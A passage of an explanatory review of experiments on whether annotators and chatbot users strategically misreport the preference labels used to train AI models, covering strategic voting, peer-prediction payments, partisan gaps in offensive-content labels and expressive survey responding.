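Under one set of preferences, the theory predicted that some players would vote for something other than the extreme closest to their own favourite. Only 11 per cent of votes there matched the prediction, but 28 per cent were the best reply to the previous round's result. Honest votes remained rare, even among players who could not work out the best lie.

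### When lying is pointless

In the groups that used the median, the median amounts for the three projects need not add up to 100. Puppe and Rollmann scaled them up or down until they did, which let some players gain by misreporting what they wanted. In one group, the medians of the true favourites were 10, 10 and 60 units, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One player wanted 20, 20 and 60. By voting for 35, 35 and 30, she could lower the third median to 30 and leave the others at 10, so that scaling gave exactly the division she wanted. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a model can adjust each feature separately.

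None of the players who could have used this trick found it. Nearly all the others had nothing to gain by lying if the rest of the group was honest. Yet only 19 per cent of votes under the median rule were honest, and that share fell over the rounds.

Lying usually did the player no harm, which helps to explain this. In the example with five raters, the one whose true score is 8 can report anything from 5 to 10 without changing the median. If everyone else had been honest, about 60 per cent of the votes cast under the median rule would have been as good for the player as any other vote. Players whose votes could affect the result were honest more often than the rest. When they could see everyone's preferences, the rates were 42 per cent and 19 per cent. Some players said afterwards that they had "tried to irritate the others", which is closer to trolling than to shading.

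Four votes in five were false even under a rule that gave most players no reason to lie, so many of the false votes under the mean may also have had little to do with strategy. Votes did stray further from the truth under the mean, as one would expect if players were trying to pull the average towards themselves. Players also earned less under the mean, averaging about 33 cents per round compared with 39 under the median.

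The game itself may have encouraged false reports. A player who votes for 100, 0 and 0 when her instruction sheet gives her favourite as 60, 25 and 15 is trying to win a game with numbers she was given, and isn't misrepresenting an opinion of her own. An annotator who calls a bad answer good has to contradict her own opinion, which she may find harder.

### A vote on real projects

People were far more honest when Puppe and Rollmann moved the vote out of the laboratory in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022). The researchers invited 510 students in groups of 17, and each group was to divide €100 between two real campus projects, a bicycle workshop and a garden. Half the groups used the mean and half the median. Each student voted once, and nobody received any money personally.

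Of the 140 students who voted, 74 had their votes combined by the mean and 66 by the median. Five in the mean condition (6.8 per cent) and six in the median condition (9.1 per cent) said they had not voted for what they really wanted. Of those five, two had cast the best possible false vote given what they believed about the rest of their group, and two more had come close. So a few people worked out how to exploit the average without being paid to do so.

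People who lie in a vote may also lie about it in a questionnaire, so these percentages could be too low. However, if many people had exaggerated under the mean, their votes should have been more extreme than those under the median. Puppe and Rollmann found no significant difference. With so few voters, they could have missed a modest amount of exaggeration, but probably not the near-universal exaggeration that theory predicts.

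Puppe and Rollmann classified 81 per cent of voters under the mean rule as overestimating their influence on the result, so these voters did not stay honest out of a sense of powerlessness. On average, one vote actually moved the division by about €4.50.

In the campus vote, unlike in the laboratory, students voted on their own preferences, earned nothing from the outcome, and had no further rounds in which to learn from the result. Any of these differences could explain why they were more honest, and Puppe and Rollmann leave it to future research to separate them. All three conditions also apply to most annotators, so the campus vote is a better guide to their behaviour than the laboratory experiment. It is still imperfect, because few people feel as strongly about a bicycle workshop as about gun control.

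### Paying people to agree

Employers often have no answer key for subjective judgements. One solution is to pay people according to how their reports compare with their peers' reports. Economists call this peer prediction, and they design the payments so that honesty is each person's best choice if she expects everyone else to be honest.

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a payment rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk with a story about Halloween. A group of children visit a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. There are two types of house, each with a different mix of the sweets, and the children don't know which type they are visiting. Each child secretly gets one sweet. A clown then asks each child what she got and pays her based on her claim and the others' claims.

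In one example of a payment rule, a player's reward depends on the claim of one other player:

| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| **She claims M&M's** | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| **She claims gummy bears** | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Let q be the chance that the other player claims M&M's. Claiming M&M's earns 0.10 + 1.40q dollars on average, and claiming gummy bears earns 1.20 − 0.90q, so claiming M&M's earns more when q is above about 0.48. Getting M&M's is some evidence that the house gives out a lot of them, so a player who gets them raises her estimate of q, while one who gets gummy bears lowers hers. If the proportions of candy put these two estimates on either side of 0.48, and everybody else is honest, each player earns most by telling the truth.

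However, if everyone claims M&M's whatever they got, each player earns $1.50, compared with an average of $0.91 for honesty. This is an equilibrium because a player who was the only one to change her claim would get just $0.30. It is called uninformative because the clown learns nothing about the sweets.

Gao and colleagues had more than 3,000 people play for 20 or 30 rounds in groups of three or four. The players could not talk to each other but could see a summary of earlier claims. When an uninformative equilibrium paid more than honesty, a majority of players settled on one. Another 411 people played alone, without payments based on agreement, and most were consistently truthful although they could have lied freely.

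The researchers also tested payment rules designed to prevent the problem. Under one rule for four players, a player earns the most when she agrees with two of the other three. If everyone makes the same claim, each gets $0.15, compared with an average of $0.50 for honesty. Rules like this discouraged players from all making the same claim, but did not make them honest.

Gao and colleagues had to infer players' strategies, since somebody who claims M&M's three times in a row may simply have received them three times. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates an unseen strategy from a series of visible actions and allows the strategy to change over time. Because Mechanical Turk workers tend to expect punishment for misbehaviour, the researchers told players that they could claim either sweet and that the clown had no way to check. This permission, which annotators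 do not receive, made lying more comfortable.

Payments of this kind can also make people more honest. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey in which John and colleagues asked psychologists about questionable research practices. Those who were offered a related payment scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, admitted to more of these practices than a comparison group did. The scheme may have worked better there because people filling in an anonymous survey have no chance to learn a common answer from earlier rounds. Honesty also took no effort in the sweets game, whereas judging two long chatbot answers does, so a reward for agreement could improve an annotator's labels by making her read the answers.

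The players who all claimed M&M's were misreporting for money and did not care what the clown learned, so their behaviour was not shading. But similar pressure could affect annotators whose vendors check them against their colleagues. An annotator with an unusual but sincere opinion might report what she expects the others to say. An annotator who wanted to push a chatbot towards gun control would be more likely to stand out, unless most of her colleagues were pushing the same way.

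### Reviewing a competitor

In the experiments on averages, players wanted a particular group decision. Reviewers can have a more direct motive if a low score for someone else improves their own chances. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) studied this with a game in which participants made artworks and reviewed each other's. One of the researchers, writing in The Conversation (*Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*), described the game as a simplified version of scientific publishing, played by 144 people in a laboratory.

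Competition led to more innovative and varied art, but also to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that participants marked down their rivals to improve their own chances. Reviewers rejected more work, but the art they accepted was no better. Balietti thought this was most likely because reviewers had strategically penalised good pieces.

The lower agreement alone would be weak evidence of strategic scoring, because competition also made the art more varied, and people may sincerely disagree more about unusual pictures. The lower scores given to rivals are stronger evidence, because a difference in taste would not normally depend on whether the artist was a competitor. Statistical tests for strategic peer grading check for much the same pattern.

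Most annotators are not competing with the chatbots they rate. An employee of an AI company who votes on a public leaderboard that ranks the company's own model would be closer to that position.

### Which of these conditions annotators and users meet

Nobody in these experiments compared chatbot answers, so their relevance to preference labels depends on how similar the circumstances are.

All the players in the voting and sweets games knew how the researchers would turn reports into a result or a payment. The games therefore can't show how much this knowledge matters by itself, although Cen and colleagues' listeners did change their clicks when they learned which clicks counted. Annotators know that their labels train a model, but they may not know whether the developer averages scores, discards outliers or keeps only the winner. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-down usually knows less.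 Still, people can guess without knowing the details that a strong opinion counts for more than a mild one, and that guess is right for many averaging rules.

When laboratory players knew what the others in their group wanted, they cast more false votes under the mean but fewer under the median. A rater whose colleagues already agree with her has little reason to exaggerate under an average, and doing so could even push the result past the one she wants. Annotators generally do not see each other's labels, but on a subject like gun control they can assume that some people disagree. The laboratory players saw the average change within minutes and became steadily less honest, while an annotator may never find out how her labels affected the model. Visitors to Arena can at least look up the rankings.

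A personal stake probably makes the largest difference to whether people misreport, judging by the contrast between the paid laboratory votes and the campus vote, though the two also differed in other ways. Annotators' pay does not normally depend on how the chatbot turns out. If it depends on anything besides hours worked, it is more likely to depend on following instructions and agreeing with colleagues, which discourages them from promoting their own views. Users have a stake in a chatbot they use every day, but one click does little to change it. Some people will care enough about a political or moral question to shade their feedback without being paid, as the bargaining players cared enough about fairness to give up money.

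The typical annotator or user therefore has less reason to misreport than the laboratory players had, and less opportunity to learn how. The very low honesty rates in those games are a poor estimate of honesty in real labelling work. Shading is more likely among people who care strongly about a topic, expect opposition and can see the result.

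## How annotators' politics and values show up in their labels

To look for shading among people who care strongly about a subject, researchers can compare the labels of annotators with different political views. Several teams have done this, mostly with labels of offensive language, which train the filters that screen online comments. They usually find some gap between political groups, but its size and direction vary, and it could have several causes besides an attempt to influence the filter.

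### Ratings of offensive posts

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk rate how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, including a question about why there is no white history month. Another five were in African American English, which people and software often mistake for abusive language. The rest contained swearing that did not target any group, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures how far someone denies racial inequality or resents minorities.

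The table gives the correlations between these views and the ratings. A negative number means that people who scored higher on the scale found the posts less racist or offensive.

| Posts | What people rated | Correlation with conservative politics | Correlation with racist beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced against Black people | Racism | −0.44 | −0.57 |
| African American English | Racism | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.09 |
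| Swearing | Offensiveness | 0.17 | Not significant |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Politics therefore accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation between raters on the prejudiced posts, 3 per cent on the posts with swearing and less than 1 per cent on the posts in African American English.

Honest raters would probably produce much the same pattern. One of the prejudiced posts claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists more or less agrees with that post, so they are unlikely to call it racist. The simplest reason for a conservative to mark down a post about mosquito bites is that she dislikes the swear word in it, although she might instead want filters to remove all swearing. The correlations may also be somewhat too high, because people answered the attitude questions after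 rating the posts and may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings.

Sap and colleagues then ran a study closer to ordinary labelling work, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. People with more racist beliefs again gave prejudiced posts lower ratings, but politics was no longer clearly linked to those ratings. It was more clearly linked to ratings of posts in African American English, which conservatives rated as more offensive and more racist. The link with racism ratings was more than twice as strong for posts containing a reclaimed slur (a coefficient of 0.47, against 0.21 for all the posts in the dialect). The raters may have judged the slur differently because they imagined different speakers.

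These differences can pass into software without anyone intending it. Sap and colleagues compared their raters with Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores text for toxicity. On the prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this analysis a pilot. They also note that some teams have selected annotators for hate-speech datasets because they were liberal. Selecting annotators this way probably changes the politics of the labels far more than any one annotator could by exaggerating.

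### When the gap runs the other way

Conservatives in the 15-post study were more lenient towards racial prejudice, but right-leaning workers were stricter than left-leaning ones in a study of online abuse of women. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues asked 109 American workers on Mechanical Turk to mark 15 tweets each as hate speech or not. Each tweet mentioned one of seven public figures likely to attract misogynistic abuse. Left-leaning workers marked 28.9 per cent as hate speech on average, and right-leaning workers 41.5 per cent.

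The workers then sorted another 15 tweets into five types of hate speech or none, with a description and examples of each type. This time left-leaning workers put 45.4 per cent into one of the hate-speech categories, compared with 62.1 per cent for centrists and 68.1 per cent for right-leaning workers. The gap between left and right was about two thirds of a standard deviation with two options and nine tenths with six.

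The content of the tweets could explain part of the contrast with Sap and colleagues' findings, since much abuse of women is crude and conservatives in the 15-post study found crude language more offensive. Hettiachchi and colleagues also measured benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection. People who scored higher on it marked more tweets as hate speech (a rank correlation of 0.48 over both rounds). If right-leaning workers also scored higher, that would help explain why they were stricter, but the researchers don't report whether they did.

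The workers were also asked different questions. Sap and colleagues asked for people's own impressions and deliberately gave no definition of racism or offensiveness. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked workers to apply a definition of hate speech, which is a narrower idea, and a worker can find a tweet disgusting without thinking it is hate speech. Three of the researchers, including a legal expert, had labelled 50 of the 140 tweets (about 36 per cent) as hate speech. In the round with two options, the share that left-leaning workers marked as hate speech was about seven percentage points lower than the experts' share, and the share that right-leaning workers marked was about six points higher. Left-leaning workers agreed with the experts' labels more often (70.3 per cent of the time, against 62.6). They may have applied the definition more carefully, or they may have shared the experts' outlook.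 Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that their expert labels do not settle what counts as hate speech.

Carelessness could also produce a gap in this direction. A worker who clicked at random would mark 50 per cent of the tweets as hate speech when there were two options, and 83 per cent when there were six options, five of which were types of hate speech. The right-leaning group's percentages were closer to these figures in both rounds, so a few extra careless workers in that group would have widened the gap. The researchers removed nine people who failed attention checks, but such checks don't catch every careless worker.

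Deliberate shading is a poor explanation for this gap, at least if people shade towards the policies usually associated with their side. Sap and colleagues note that American conservatives tend to place more value on free speech, while liberals tend to see more harm in hate speech. Conservatives who wanted a permissive filter would therefore mark fewer tweets than liberals who wanted a strict one, but the average gap runs the other way. Some individuals may still have shaded their labels.

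### How much disagreement follows party

The gap between two parties' average labels can look large even when members of the same party disagree with each other nearly as much as with their opponents. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) measured disagreement within and between parties in two existing datasets. One has 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, which Democrats, Republicans and independents had labelled as offensive or not. They took 5,000 comments from the other, which covers Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and is labelled for toxicity.

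They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, and used a similar measure for agreement between groups.

| Raters | YouTube: with own group | YouTube: with everyone else | Other sites: with own group | Other sites: with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
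| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

If most members of each party were pushing the labels in their party's direction, they should agree with one another much more than with outsiders. Democrats agreed with one another barely more than with outsiders, and Republicans slightly less. Party explains little of the disagreement in these data. A small number of committed people could still be shading their labels without being noticed, because annotators differ in so many other ways.

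Political differences in ratings do not always run in the expected direction. One comment insulted Democrats and joked that they would soon count abortions as Covid deaths. About 78 per cent of the Republicans who rated it found it offensive, compared with 66 per cent of the Democrats. Only a few people rated each comment, and Pandita and colleagues picked this one as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about the parties in general. But a Republican who wanted a filter to allow attacks on Democrats would have had good reason to call the comment harmless, and most did not.

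The people who labelled the YouTube comments also guessed how members of other political groups would label them. Independents guessed each party's labels more accurately than the opposing party did. So a partisan who exaggerates to cancel out the other side's labels may misjudge what those labels will be.

*DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019) found even less sign of a political gap among Dutch newspaper subscribers. The researchers asked subscribers how biased they found articles they had read, and received ratings of 1,536 articles from 3,926 people. They had expected that they might need to correct for raters' politics, but they saw no significant difference between political groups and used the ratings as they were. Raters on the extreme right seemed less inclined to call articles biased, but they made up only 0.14 per cent of the sample.

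However, their comparison could easily have missed a gap between the groups, because it pooled all the articles when measuring how often each group called them biased. If left-leaning readers called right-leaning articles biased and right-leaning readers did the reverse, the totals could be identical. Subscribers also chose which articles to rate, mostly from a newspaper whose outlook they presumably found acceptable.

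Similar problems would arise with preference labels for chatbots. A rater who dislikes swearing will give every post that contains it a worse score, but her dislike won't show when she chooses between two polite answers. Suppose conservatives take half a point off an answer for swearing and liberals take off nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, conservatives would choose a clean answer over an otherwise equal one that swears about 62 per cent of the time, and liberals 50 per cent. If only one pair in 50 contains one answer that swears and one that doesn't, the difference between the groups averaged over all pairs is about a quarter of a percentage point. A developer who looked only at that average might conclude that raters' values hardly matter. But the same raters could disagree sharply over pairs of answers about gun control, and those are also the pairs where somebody might want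 to shade their labels.

### Telling coders which party is speaking

Researchers cannot randomly assign people's politics, so a correlation between politics and labels may come from age, education or something else. But they can randomly vary what a coder knows about a text. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer did this in 2018 with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed anything that identified the party, then randomly added the name of one of four parties to some statements and left others without a name. Ten coders judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

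Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, reanalysed the data and got the same results. Naming the Greens made coders 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, mostly because they called fewer statements "neutral". Naming the far-right Freedom Party made them more likely to call a statement negative. Naming either of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

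The coders may have made a sensible inference from the party's name. One of the statements called for "a modern and objective immigration policy", which is ambiguous. From the Greens it probably means a more open policy, and from the Freedom Party a stricter one. Using that knowledge is a mistake if the researchers wanted to measure only what the text states, but not if they wanted to know what the party meant. The experiment measures the effect of the party's name, not of the coders' own politics, so the 22 points are not evidence of favouritism towards the Greens.

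Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements to four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. Party names moved the models' labels in the same directions as they had moved people's, and the centrist parties' names, which had not affected people's labels, also had an effect. Naming the Austrian Greens raised the chance of a "positive" label by 14 or 46 points, depending on the statistical model. The kind of statistical model that gave 46 points had given 22 for people. Vallejo Vera and Driggers think the language models had learned which parties tend to appear alongside which views. Language models such as GPT-3.5 presumably had no political aim when labelling, so the similar pattern in human coders' labels is poor evidence that the coders had one.

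Names could affect feedback on chatbots in a similar way if a rater knows which company made each answer and has an opinion of that company. Arena avoids this problem by hiding the names during voting.

### People who dislike AI

A person who dislikes AI might want to spoil the data it learns from. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) was not designed to test this, but it measured attitudes to AI and compared them with labels. The 2,784 annotators checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read off tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and planted the errors. Every figure had a correct answer. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had filled in a survey about AI and automation, in what looked like an unrelated study.

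Beck and colleagues found that people with more negative attitudes to AI corrected more of its suggestions. These people caught more of the errors but also changed more figures that were already right. Overall they were more accurate than people who liked AI, and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The difference in needless corrections appeared in a simpler comparison of the groups, and the researchers do not list it among the differences that remained after adjustment.

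People who are more sceptical of suggestions can score higher on accuracy without being better at spotting errors. Beck and colleagues scored seven tables for each person, four of which contained an error, so rejecting every suggestion would score 57 per cent and accepting every one would score 43 per cent. If a sceptic were ten percentage points more likely to reject any suggestion, right or wrong, she would gain an average of 0.4 of a table on the errors and lose 0.3 on the correct figures, raising her accuracy by about 1.4 points. If most of the suggestions had been correct, the same suspicion would have lowered her accuracy.

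Ordinary distrust explains these results well. Someone who expects an AI to make mistakes will look for them and sometimes see one that isn't there. The people who disliked AI fixed more of its errors, which a saboteur who wanted it to learn the wrong figures would have left alone. The needless corrections could also come from a wish to make the AI look bad, but nothing in the data specifically supports that explanation.

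Half the annotators were offered a 75 pence bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth. This might have discouraged deliberate false corrections, since payments for accuracy have reduced partisan gaps in judgements of news headlines. The bonus had no clear effect on accuracy or on needless corrections. But it was small, most people could not expect to win it, and Beck and colleagues do not separately report its effect on people who disliked AI.

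### Choosing what to flag

Annotators usually label whatever they are given, but users choose what to react to, which gives partisans another way to influence the result. On Birdwatch, which Twitter later renamed Community Notes, volunteers flag posts they consider misleading and write notes that add context, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, Allen, Martel and Rand found that volunteers were more likely to flag posts from the other political side and to rate notes highly when the writer was on their own side.

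Most of the flags still seem to have been reasonable. Allen, Martel and Rand had professional fact-checkers look at 57 tweets that volunteers had flagged, and 86 per cent were considered misleading by at least one checker, according to MIT Sloan. This standard is generous, because a tweet counts as misleading even if every other checker thought it was fine. The check also covers only flagged tweets, so it can't show how many misleading ones the volunteers didn't flag because they liked the message.

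Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, tested whether partisanship makes people worse at identifying misinformation. They had 2,380 Americans scroll through a feed of true, false and non-political headlines, flag any they thought were false and explain why. They also analysed data from Community Notes. More politically motivated people flagged more, and their flags were more one-sided, but they distinguished true from false at least as well as less motivated people. The paper had not been peer reviewed.

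Martel and colleagues explain this by separating the wish to be accurate from the wish to help one's side. The first gives people a reason to flag false headlines from either side, and the second gives them a reason to flag the other side's headlines, true or false. Both motives apply to false headlines from the other side, so someone with strong political feelings can flag very selectively without making many mistakes.

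Suppose a volunteer sees 100 false posts from each political side and flags 40 from the other side and 10 from her own. All 50 flags are correct and sincere, so she has not shaded her feedback. But a filter trained on her flags would get four times as many examples of misinformation from her opponents as from her own side. A chatbot user can create the same kind of imbalance by clicking thumbs-down only when a factual mistake hurts her side. Even if the developer checked every click and found it justified, the model could still end up lopsided.

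Volunteers have more room to shade their votes on notes, since they can call an accurate note unhelpful because it embarrasses their side. They may also sincerely find it unhelpful. The checkers' verdicts on 57 tweets can't show which is true, because the checkers assessed the tweets, not the votes.

### From a gap to an intention

Leaving carelessness aside, the average label in each political group reflects what its members honestly think plus whatever they add on purpose. The gap between two groups is therefore

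observed gap = honest gap + gap added by shading

The 12.6-point gap between left-leaning and right-leaning workers in the misogyny study could come from honest disagreement, deliberate shading or both, because the labels show only the total difference. If the groups' honest opinions differ at all in the observed direction, shading can have added at most a net 12.6 points to the gap. Under the same assumption, large-scale shading along party lines is unlikely where the political gap is close to zero.

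But shading could exceed this ceiling. If the groups' honest opinions differ in the opposite direction from the observed gap, shading could have added more than the gap itself. People in the same group who shade in opposite directions cancel each other out, so a small gap does not rule out a lot of individual shading. Careless labels can also hide a real difference by pulling both groups towards the same random pattern. Most of these raters were also taking part in academic studies, and they may have been less keen to influence the result than someone who knows that a popular chatbot will learn from her choices.

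Better measures of raters' attitudes would not show whether raters deliberately shade their labels. Sap and colleagues' attitude scales predict ratings better than party does, and a still better scale might predict them almost perfectly. But a gun-control supporter who sincerely prefers pro-control answers and one who exaggerates that preference would both score high on a scale of support for gun control. None of these studies randomly varied whether people thought their labels would be used to train AI.

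Hettiachchi and colleagues came closest to evidence about motives when they interviewed nine other Mechanical Turk workers about how they labelled tweets. One woman, who had done such work for more than four years, said she "would prefer to train" the system to allow some leeway, because not everything that offends people is meant to. She said that putting her values first sometimes got her into trouble but was worth it. She clearly had an aim for what the system should learn, but she may also have sincerely believed that accidental offence isn't hate speech, in which case she would have given the same labels in a practice batch. She also said she follows a requester's rules even when she disagrees with them.

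Another worker, who called the idea of hate speech a thinly veiled attempt at censorship, had as strong a political reason as anyone in the group to shade his labels. But he said that he did what his "overlord" told him and took the money, and that being subjective was "a big no-no" because some requesters then refuse to pay. A third had a good enough reputation on the platform to feel free to use his own judgment, and he assumed that requesters were paying partly for his experience. Nine interviews can't show how common any of these attitudes is, and workers may not admit to a researcher that they ignore instructions. For most of the nine, though, the risk of losing payment outweighed their own views about what counts as hate speech.

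## Experiments that separate partisan answers from sincere beliefs

Survey researchers also find political gaps in answers that may or may not be sincere, but many of their questions have a correct answer. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) gives an example from 1988. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. More than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said that unemployment had improved, compared with about 30 per cent of strong Democrats. The strong Democrats who did not say so may have believed their answers, or they may have been unwilling to give Reagan credit.

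To separate partisan answers from sincere beliefs, researchers pay a randomly chosen half of the respondents for each correct answer. Because the split is random, the two halves should know about the same amount. If the parties' answers are closer together in the paid half, the unpaid answers exaggerated the gap between the parties. Another approach is to ask a question so easy that almost nobody could honestly get it wrong.

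### Paying for correct answers

In 2004 and again in 2008, when George W. Bush was president, Prior and colleagues asked national samples five questions about the economy, such as what the unemployment rate was and what share of people lacked health insurance. In 2004, 618 people completed the survey, and some could earn $1 for each correct answer. Of the 1,511 people who completed it in 2008, a third could earn $2 per correct answer, and another third read an appeal that called accuracy "really important" but offered no money.

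The researchers sorted the wrong answers by which party they favored. Answers that overstated how well the economy was doing favored Republicans, and answers that understated it favored Democrats. Partisan bias is the share of errors that favored the respondent's own party minus the share that favored the other party. The table leaves out independents and people whose questions mentioned Bush by name.

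| Group | Errors that suited own party (%) | Correct (%) | Errors that suited other party (%) | Partisan bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both surveys, no payment | 39.6 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 11.5 |
| Both surveys, payment | 34.8 | 36.5 | 28.7 | 6.1 |
| 2008 only, no payment | 38.3 | 33.2 | 28.4 | 9.9 |
| 2008 only, payment | 34.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 3.8 |
| 2008 only, appeal | 34.9 | 33.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 |

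Payment cut the bias by almost half across the two surveys. This estimate is rough because it comes from 885 people, and its margin of error ranges from almost no reduction to a reduction of about ten points. The unpaid appeal reduced the bias about as much as payment did.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, also found that small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They ran one experiment in a large political survey in 2008 and another on Mechanical Turk in 2012. Prior and colleagues put the reduction at slightly more than half, but warn against comparing it directly with their own figure, because Bullock and colleagues dropped questions on which the parties did not differ.

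A made-up example shows how the payments are supposed to work. Suppose a Republican in 2008 thinks the answer flattering to Bush has a 30 per cent chance of being right and the unflattering one a 70 per cent chance. If a correct answer pays $2, the unflattering answer earns her $1.40 on average and the flattering one 60 cents. She will give the flattering answer only if cheering for Bush is worth more than 80 cents to her. If she instead puts the chances at 45 and 55 per cent, the honest answer earns her only 20 cents more on average, and a mild wish to cheer will outweigh that.

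Someone guessing among four options expects to earn 50 cents whichever he picks, so he may as well pick the one that suits his party. He would have a reason to stop if "don't know" paid, say, 75 cents. When Bullock and colleagues paid for "don't know" as well as for correct answers, the partisan gap shrank further. So some of the gap that remains when researchers pay only for correct answers comes from people who know they are guessing, rather than from sincere belief.

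Prior and colleagues' results fit this account in another way. When nobody asked for accuracy, people who knew a lot about politics were the most biased. Payments and appeals reduced their bias but made no difference to people who knew little. Mentioning Bush in the questions seemed to halve the effect of payments and appeals, although that difference could easily be chance.

Payment also makes people's judgements of news headlines less partisan. In one experiment with about 920 people, the effect was small but clear, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in partisan bias. But the paid groups were not significantly better than the unpaid ones at telling true headlines from false ones.

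### The inauguration photographs

On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency in 2017, his press secretary claimed that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed a far bigger crowd at one of Barack Obama's inaugurations. Over the next two days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults for *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017). They showed everyone unlabeled photographs of the two crowds. They asked half the people which president's inauguration each photograph showed, and the other half which photograph had more people in it.

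| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which president does each photograph belong to? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photograph has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

Someone who had not seen the photographs before could honestly get the question about the presidents wrong, but an honest mistake about which crowd is bigger is much less likely with both pictures on the screen. If Trump voters were as careless as Clinton voters, about 13 in 100 Trump voters gave the wrong answer for some reason other than carelessness. Schaffner and Luks conclude that these voters were showing support for Trump, which would make their answers expressive responding.

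This is better evidence of insincerity than the payment experiments, because it does not depend on what people know about the economy. But a Trump voter who thought journalists had picked a misleading photograph may have sincerely answered about the real crowds rather than the ones in the pictures.

*Do people lie about their beliefs to express support for their in-group?* points out that Schaffner and Luks had not registered their plan in advance, so their result needed checking. Ross and Levy repeated the study in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump* and got the same result with a smaller effect, according to *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, an entry in FORRT's replication database. The original survey took place during a heated public argument about the photographs it used. Few of the chatbot answers that annotators compare will be the subject of such an argument.

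### What a smaller gap means

Paying people for accurate answers can shrink a partisan gap even if nobody was hiding a belief. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who does not know the unemployment rate and reasons that it must be high because a Republican is president. If she is paid for accuracy, she may notice that this is a poor way to guess and think again. Her unpaid answer was lazy, but it was her own judgement.

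Respondents may also guess what the researcher wants. The appeal for accuracy in the 2008 survey hardly changed the share of correct answers, which went from 33.2 to 33.5 per cent. It mostly replaced errors that suited a person's own party with errors that suited the other one. If people had been hiding the right answer, the share of correct answers should have risen more. Respondents seem instead to have leaned away from their party because someone had asked them to be careful, and Prior and colleagues acknowledge that such overcorrection is possible. The payment results seem less open to this objection, since in the two surveys combined, correct answers replaced most of the party-friendly errors that disappeared.

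Some recent work finds almost no insincerity. After Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, tested whether they meant it. In April and May 2025, Graham asked more than 2,500 people to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published, so nobody could look up the answers. He offered a randomly chosen group $2 for getting a number right. Republicans were more positive than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the offer and by 0.38 with it, and the offer's effect on this gap was not statistically significant.

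Graham also checked how people had reached their answers. Those who could earn the bonus took longer and were more likely to look things up, so the payment increased effort. But they wrote much the same reasoning as the others, and the extra effort did not bring the two parties' answers closer. Graham concludes that the gap mostly reflected sincere beliefs.

Asking questions with unknown answers made cheating impossible, but it may also have weakened the incentive to answer sincerely. Suppose a Republican thinks an optimistic growth figure has a 5 per cent chance of being exactly right and a gloomier one has a 10 per cent chance. Switching to the gloomier figure would raise her average payment by 10 cents. Many people would give up 10 cents to cheer for their president, so Graham's result is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if people had felt sure of the answer.

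Graham told Dolan that about 40 per cent of the published estimates of expressive responding are null, and that other null results have probably gone unpublished. His review of two decades of this research attributes about a quarter of the partisan bias in surveys to expressive responding, according to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. That quarter covers every case in which people's answers are more partisan than their underlying perceptions. Graham thinks researchers still can't tell how much of it is lying and how much is biased reasoning as people form an answer. Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* reviews the evidence for insincerity in particular and calls it "limited and ambiguous".

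People who knowingly give wrong answers in these surveys are not necessarily shading. Prior and colleagues mention that some partisans may do so to influence public opinion, which would be close to shading, while others just enjoy cheering for their side. Payment discourages both, so it doesn't separate the two motives. These surveys also did not vary whether people thought a system would learn from their answers, as the bargaining and music experiments did.

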